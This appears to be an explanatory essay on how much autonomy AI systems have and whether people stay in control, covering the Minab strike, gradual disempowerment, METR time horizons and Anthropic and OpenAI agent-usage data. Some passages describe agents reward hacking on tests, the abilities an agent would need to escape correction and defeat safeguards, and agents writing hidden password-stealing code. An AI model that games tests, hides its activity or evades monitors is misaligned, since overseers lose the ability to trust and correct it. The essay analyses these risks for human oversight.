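On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told several news organisations that the United States carried out the strike, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

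The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence from many sources, to choose its targets. Senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven didn't launch the weapons. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported.

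US databases listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2017, new walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base next to it, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. One analyst spotted changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

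Everyone who has described the strike in detail agrees that the records were wrong, but they disagree about what part AI played in letting the error through.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (March 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades and that military lawyers reviewed, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

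In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The officials listed three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images, and too much reliance on Maven. Staff fed the Minab site into the system with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

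These accounts are fairly compatible, since Albergotti's sources mostly explain how a school came to be on the list, while Bloomberg's explain why nobody took it off. Albergotti was also most worried about whether human reviewers could keep up with the number of targets that AI compiled. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. Teams can check many targets in parallel and in advance, so reviewers may have had longer than that for each one, but Bloomberg's sources said that the pace left less time for additional confirmation. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that such short review periods make meaningful human control over targets increasingly difficult.

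If Bloomberg's sources are right, control failed because people didn't notice the problem, and nobody could correct the result afterwards. The case would also closely resemble one that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined, in which the makers of a weapon know its limits but leave responsibility to a commander who overestimates it. Palantir regarded data quality as the government's responsibility, while some Maven users seem to have thought that the software ensured it.

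The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Minab strike by 26 November. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review of the strike. The evidence of over-reliance comes from unnamed officials, and nobody has shown that a slower process without Maven would have caught the mistake. Reports also differ on what the AI did. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic's Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti described Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The strike is therefore strong evidence that a human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the facts, but weaker evidence that AI made the checking worse.

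Since the strike, Palantir has added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. They could prevent another strike like the one in Minab, but they could also encourage people to believe that the software is doing the checking, which would now be partly true.

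### Gradual disempowerment

In all of these cases somebody could point to a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people might lose control without one. Their subject is less the control of any particular AI than people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions such as markets and governments serve people's interests tolerably well today.
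2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.
3. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less. Workers who go on strike, or soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, have less power if a machine can do their job.
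4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as products that are profitable because they are addictive. AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that earns more by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let it replace more of them.
6. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

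The argument depends most on its third step. That step has some historical support, since states that live on oil revenue and hardly tax their citizens tend to be less democratic, though political scientists dispute how much of this the oil explains. The idea also predates Kulveit and colleagues, who cite Critch and Russell's 2023 description of a gradual handover of control to AI systems, driven by competition between institutions.

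This can happen without any single system being very autonomous. For example, a tax office where 100 clerks assess returns might buy a program that drafts the assessments, and keep ten clerks to read and approve them. The program would rate low on every scale of autonomy, because it does one task and a person approves each result. But the other 90 clerks could no longer disrupt tax collection by going on strike. If police forces, newspapers and armies make similar changes, people will have less bargaining power everywhere, even though someone still supervises every AI system.

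This scenario is a forecast, however. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The final stage also seems to need AI that can replace nearly all human work, including that of the ten remaining clerks, and such systems would be highly autonomous in ability. The final stage therefore isn't a counterexample to the claim that low autonomy keeps people in control, but the beginning may be, if people give up their influence while systems are still simple and can't win it back later.

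The answer also depends on who counts as "people". In the tax office, the director still fully controls the program, but the clerks and taxpayers have lost some control. Someone who only wants to know whether humans can switch off their machines could accept the argument so far and still not be worried.

### Did the institutions fail, or the control of AI?

Many people who have studied these cases think it is wrong to blame the machine. In RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the university's Nataliya Ilyushina compared Robodebt to giving a job to an underqualified employee and said that "it is not the machine that failed". The Royal Commission called the scheme a "costly failure of public administration". The law professor Rebecca Crootof makes the same case about Minab in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026),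 arguing that the Pentagon developed a programme to reduce civilian harm and then scrapped it. Bloomberg's sources said that US Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site before the strike.

This view is right about responsibility, and it explains Robodebt better than loss of control over a machine does. The government still controlled its software, because officials could direct the program and stop it, and others had told them what was wrong. For a while, though, the Australian public had lost control of its government.

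The explanation fits the other cases less well. The radiologists who accepted bad advice were doing their best in an experiment, not working for a negligent hospital, and a good institution would have to be designed around people's tendency to accept such advice. The fund company in 2010 used an ordinary tool in a way that any large investor might have. Crootof herself doesn't think keeping a person in the loop solves the problem. She cites the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In her account, the ship's combat system labelled the airliner a fighter jet, and the crew believed the label despite contradictory data.

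Blaming institutions also concedes that people don't stay in control of AI just because it can do little without them. If they also need accurate records, enough time, staff whose job is to look for errors, and leaders who listen to warnings, then low autonomy is only one of several conditions for control, and the others are hard to maintain. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides.

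Low autonomy still gives people some control. If they notice a problem and want to fix it, they can generally do so by ordinary means, such as audits, appeals and automatic cut-offs. None of these systems resisted correction. The government was able to end Robodebt's income averaging, a five-second pause interrupted the crash, and Palantir could change Maven once it saw a reason to. This is a substantial advantage over a system that might hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere, and it is close to what the *International AI Safety Report* meant in February when it said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. But low autonomy doesn't ensure that people will notice a problem or want to fix it. Gradual disempowerment most directly threatens their willingness to fix it, because an institution that no longer depends on the people it harms has less reason to stop.

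## How much can AI systems now do without a person?

Robodebt's program couldn't stop officials from switching it off. Whether people can count on the same being true of the best current AI systems depends on what those systems can do. The most often cited measure of this is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was hard to tell what AI benchmark scores meant for real work. For almost anyone, "a task that takes a programmer an afternoon" is easier to understand than a score of 70% on a coding test they haven't seen.

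### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging in length from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Each task comes with everything needed to do it, and a program can check the result. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a long task must also be hard to split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

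METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), whereas the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

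Next, METR connects the AI model to tools, as a developer would to build any agent, and adjusts the set-up on a small set of practice tasks. The agent attempts each task in the main set six times, working through many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. Reviewers check for cheating before they accept the results.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. It uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 1, and it puts human time on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from 20 hours to 40. The formula can be written as

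p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where p(t) is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls off with each doubling of task length. When t equals H, the two logarithms cancel out, the exponential is 1, and the probability is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6. Let d be the number of times 40 hours must be halved to reach the model's 80% horizon. By the formula, exp(−0.6 × d) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so 0.6 × d = 1.39 and d is about 2.3. Halving 40 hours 2.3 times means dividing it by about five, so the 80% horizon is about 8 hours. The model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working week, and an 80% chance of completing one that takes a working day.

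The same curve gives very different answers for other standards of reliability:

| Required chance of success | Longest task on this curve |
|---|---|
| 99% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 10% | 500 hours |

METR publishes only the 50% and 80% horizons. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* referred to tasks that take half an hour, when METR was publishing 50% horizons of several hours. The report probably gave a shorter time because it used a stricter standard of reliability.

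A model that has a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks of that length. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon it first put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at around a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks the model does reliably could depend on it for some jobs well beyond its 80% horizon, but people usually don't know until they try.

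### From minutes to a working week

The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and March 2025, according to METR's summary of the first paper (2025). At that rate, it slightly more than triples each year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or about seven months. But for models released since 2023 it was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161), or about sevenfold growth a year. The old suite gave 165 days for the same period. Some of the difference came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, and both changes make the trend line steeper.

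The table below gives the revised estimates for some of the models. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
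| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

To get these intervals, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its own tasks and runs, then refits the curve to each one. For Opus 4.6 the top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom. METR can use the curve to locate the point where a model fails half the time only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 few such tasks were left. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

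In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR considered this roughly in line with the trend, and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

METR needed harder tasks and added some in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year.

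A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, just inside the January interval. The update is therefore good evidence that progress hasn't slowed since January, but little evidence that it has sped up. The update also surprised people who follow the subject professionally. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

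METR no longer relies on time horizons alone to judge the newest models. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on a machine learning task, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

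### Work that no program can check

These time-horizon figures probably make the models look more capable than they are, because a program can score every task behind them, and developers can most easily train models on that sort of work. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well in coding and maths, where a computer can check solutions. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

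In its November update, METR also tested models on work that takes judgement and gives no quick feedback. One task was to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. Still, METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated all the models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running.

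In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments seem to come from the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release in September. If human ratings set the standard, a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with the raters, even when its judgment is better. This objection applies less to the evaluation-design task, because METR's staff were the intended users and could decide what was useful to them.

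Other results support this. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test. Outside METR, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on jobs its staff assign them than on METR's original tasks.

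It is hard to predict how long this gap will last. METR has few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, which suggests that they are improving, but two verbal grades are not enough to establish a trend. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

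For now, people contribute something to long projects that the models can't. That is a reason to expect companies to keep employing them, at least for a while, but it is only weak reassurance that people will stay in control. An agent with poor judgement and a long time horizon can spend the equivalent of a working week pursuing the wrong measure of success. The programmer who left an agent to move her billing records overnight has more to check in the morning if the agent is highly skilled. If it also chose badly what to check in its own work, she can't rely on its report.

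### How reliable are the numbers?

The working-week figure depends heavily on guesses about how long people need. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. According to Faisal, human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. To measure them, METR would have to pay several experts to spend a week on each task, and some of them would fail. As a result, the longest time horizons have the least human data behind them.

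In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in the times people took to finish the tasks matter. METR's method treats the length of each task as exactly known, leaves out the people who tried and failed, and makes no allowance for tasks that only one or two people finished. Carrying this uncertainty through the whole calculation made the confidence intervals for time horizons 14% wider.

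If two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after ten, METR records four hours, although the task is evidently harder than that. A model that solves it should count as having done a longer task. Counting the failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

A bigger risk is an error that affects every task in the same direction, such as the contractors all being unusually fast or slow. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

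However, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that halves all the human times also halves every model's horizon and leaves the doubling time unchanged. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. So someone who thinks METR's horizons are 2.3 times too high should expect models to reach any given level only about four months later than METR's figures imply.

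More skilled people may have done METR's harder tasks, which would bias its estimate of the doubling time. METR's times for the harder tasks would be too short compared with its times for the easier ones, and time horizons would have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

Time horizon estimates also depend on choices made in fitting the curve. METR acknowledged in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) that these choices matter more as fewer tasks remain that models fail. It had just corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

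The most thorough statistical criticism comes from the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated how difficulty rises with length, using data from 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

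To compare the methods, they fitted each one to four fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and used it to predict the results on the remaining fifth. Their two methods beat the standard one on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, all three methods gave nearly the same estimates.

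The flat stretch therefore has little effect on recent estimates, but it raises a question about the November ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between time and difficulty may not stay steady for tasks longer than those in the existing suite, which go up to 30 hours, less than a working week. If day-long and week-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon fivefold, from a day to a week. If difficulty instead rose steeply with task length, a real improvement would barely raise it.

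Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). METR may therefore have measured the models' relative ability at software tasks very well, but the number of hours less accurately. This fits ErnestScribbler's result, and it means the direction and speed of the trend on the chart deserve more trust than any single point.

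An agent can sometimes cheat by passing the automatic test without doing what the task's designer wanted, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR removed 15 tasks in January, generally because they were confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored. It also uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating in the runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR settles the scores.

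Undetected cheating could greatly inflate a measured horizon. Suppose the model with a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6 cheated, and this raised its apparent success rate at that length from 50% to 60%, with a matching shift at other lengths. METR would then measure a horizon of about 64 hours. But if reviewers mark every cheating run as a failure, they may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly. Cheating also matters for control in its own right, because it means an agent used its skill in a way nobody wanted.

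### What a time horizon doesn't measure

The hours in an AI's time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person. METR says explicitly that a 40-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can work alone for 40 hours, though people often read it that way. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent four times as fast would finish a 40-hour task in 10 hours. An agent with a time horizon of only a few minutes can also run for weeks on a series of small jobs, such as sorting each email as it arrives.

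A 40-hour time horizon also does not mean that the AI could replace an employee for a week, because METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who has never seen the project. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need much less than 40 hours, and would know things about the company that aren't in the instructions.

Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) reported that they were about the same in maths as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter than in software for tasks in which an agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models had poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These results are for 2025 models, and newer ones have probably improved, but the gap was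 too large to assume without testing that the software figure applies to other work. In some fields the measure may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time a task takes a person was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed.

The most important limit of a time horizon is that it measures ability, not independence from human control. In METR's tests, a person chooses the goal, the agent has permission to do what the task needs, and nobody tries to stop it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much people allow agents to do elsewhere, or of whether an agent would pursue aims of its own. They do show that leading systems are no longer limited to brief tasks in software, which undermines half of the usual reassurance that today's systems act only briefly and on instruction. They don't undermine the other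 half, because every task in the suite is still an instruction.

To escape correction, an agent would need some abilities that METR's tasks involve, such as finding security flaws and recovering from its own errors over a long project. It would also need abilities that the tasks mostly leave out, such as hiding its activity from people who are looking for it and changing their defences. A time horizon of a working week doesn't show that a model could escape correction, but it does remove the easiest argument that it couldn't, which was that it would lose track of any plan within an hour.

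How reliable an agent must be also depends on what it is trying to do. An employer who wants an agent to succeed 99% of the time can give the model with the 40-hour horizon only 12-minute tasks. An agent trying to get past a safeguard might need just one success in ten attempts, if nobody noticed the failures. On the same curve, a 10% chance of success corresponds to tasks of about 500 hours. That figure is only an illustration, because it extends the curve far beyond any task in the January suite. Repeated attempts also help less than they would if each were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected from independent attempts. Still, the length of task at which an agent becomes dangerous depends on whether people catch its failures.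 An agent that is shut down after its first failed attempt has to be reliable, so its useful horizon is much shorter.

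## How much autonomy are AI systems given in practice?

In METR's tests, an agent has every permission its task needs, and nobody interrupts it. People who use agents at work can refuse to let the agent run a command, take over halfway through, or never hand over a long task. The most detailed public account of what these users do is a study of autonomy by Anthropic, which sells such an agent. It was published in February 2026 and uses data from late 2025 and early 2026.

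The study draws on two sources: Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic can follow a piece of work in Claude Code from start to finish, but nearly all of that work is software. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't tell which requests come from the same agent, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) and examined each one separately. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevent Anthropic's staff from reading the data themselves.

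### How long users let Claude Code work

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study. But between October 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people came back from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

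People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which no action waits for the user's consent, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they used it more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

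That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Counting interruptions also leaves out the problems that people didn't catch.

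Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. This lets people weigh in on decisions they might otherwise have missed, but only if the model recognises that there is something to ask about. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

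Some of these figures are probably out of date. When Anthropic collected them, new users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on Claude Code's subscription plans, so new users there now have to change the settings if they want to approve each action.

### A million tool calls

The tool calls from the public API suggest that people were usually involved and that agents seldom did anything permanent:

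| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A human is involved in some way | 73% |
| A human is involved, simplest tasks only | 87% |
| A human is involved, most complex tasks only | 67% |
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% |

The figures for human involvement are upper bounds on the involvement visible to Claude. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance because the text included a message somebody had written for another purpose. However, the figures don't include any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see.

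People were least involved in the most complex work. Approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds, and the people who bring complex tasks may also be the ones who trust the agent most.

The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 in this sample alone. If every action had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But such actions must be concentrated in certain products. An agent that emails customers takes mostly irreversible actions, while one that edits code may go for weeks without taking any. Many irreversible actions are also harmless, such as sending an unnecessary meeting reminder.

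Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk but only 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, which seems low given that people can lose their savings this way. Few groups scored high on both. In one that did, with 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, agents wrote hidden code to steal passwords for other software. Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests.

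Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Lawyers and doctors can't check an agent's output as easily, which may slow the spread of autonomy in their fields. If autonomy spreads there anyway, the reassuring averages from software won't apply.

### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from three pieces of evidence that there was a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. First, the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump each time Anthropic released a better model, so something other than ability seemed to limit their length. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Third, METR had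 estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours, yet even the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes.

The third comparison is the weakest, as Anthropic partly admits. METR's five hours are how long the task would take a person, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, leaving no gap. The staff data are better evidence because they show people intervening less while getting better results. But Anthropic's engineers know the product unusually well, and the model improved over those months.

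The study may also have missed some of the most autonomous work. Its Claude Code figures cover only sessions in which a person types instructions, so they leave out agents that other programs start automatically.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have repeated the February measurements, but it published a different study of the same product in June. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100.

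The people who understood their task best delegated the most. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Experts were also about twice as likely to achieve a success that Anthropic could verify, for example through passing tests. This is mildly good news for human control, since the users who delegate the most are also the best able to judge the results. However, experts have about five times as much to read after each instruction.

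### Inside the AI companies

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that before June its agents had worked fewer hours in total than its researchers. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In October the average was 5.7 agent workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking on her agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of their work.

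OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) came out in November and estimated how often agents finish a task without any human intervention. The main figures, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), were:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

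From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to stop delegating tasks the agents would fail, the success rate would have risen even with the same models.

When agents succeed at longer tasks, they have often had help. The September report found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions where the result was uncertain.

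People also kept the largest decisions. In September, OpenAI wrote that its staff still chose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decided whether to expand, halt or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. By November this had begun to change. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers it interviewed credited people with them, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reported that the researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

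Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, grades the company's research tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4, Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction and a person only supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August, and that none had reached level 5. Claude did the grading itself, so the exact share may be inaccurate. The share also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Claude can lead a task that then fails or needs a person's help.

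Automated systems do most of the monitoring at this scale. One checks Anthropic's agents before they act, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 20,000 actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer, IT之家 reported. People at Anthropic are therefore on the loop mainly through software that selects what they review.

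The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the rise to 26% is less dramatic than it looks, because delegating tasks isn't the same as automating the whole process they belong to. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He thinks this human bottleneck is good, since people don't need to be in the loop on every task if the process as a whole has enough points where they can oversee it. His argument gives a reason to expect such points to survive, but people may not use them well, especially with ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

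### Are benchmarks exaggerating what agents do at work?

According to METR, the best models can finish benchmark tasks that take a person about a working week. But according to OpenAI, its agents in October failed to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam argues from this gap that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them badly overstate what AI can do.

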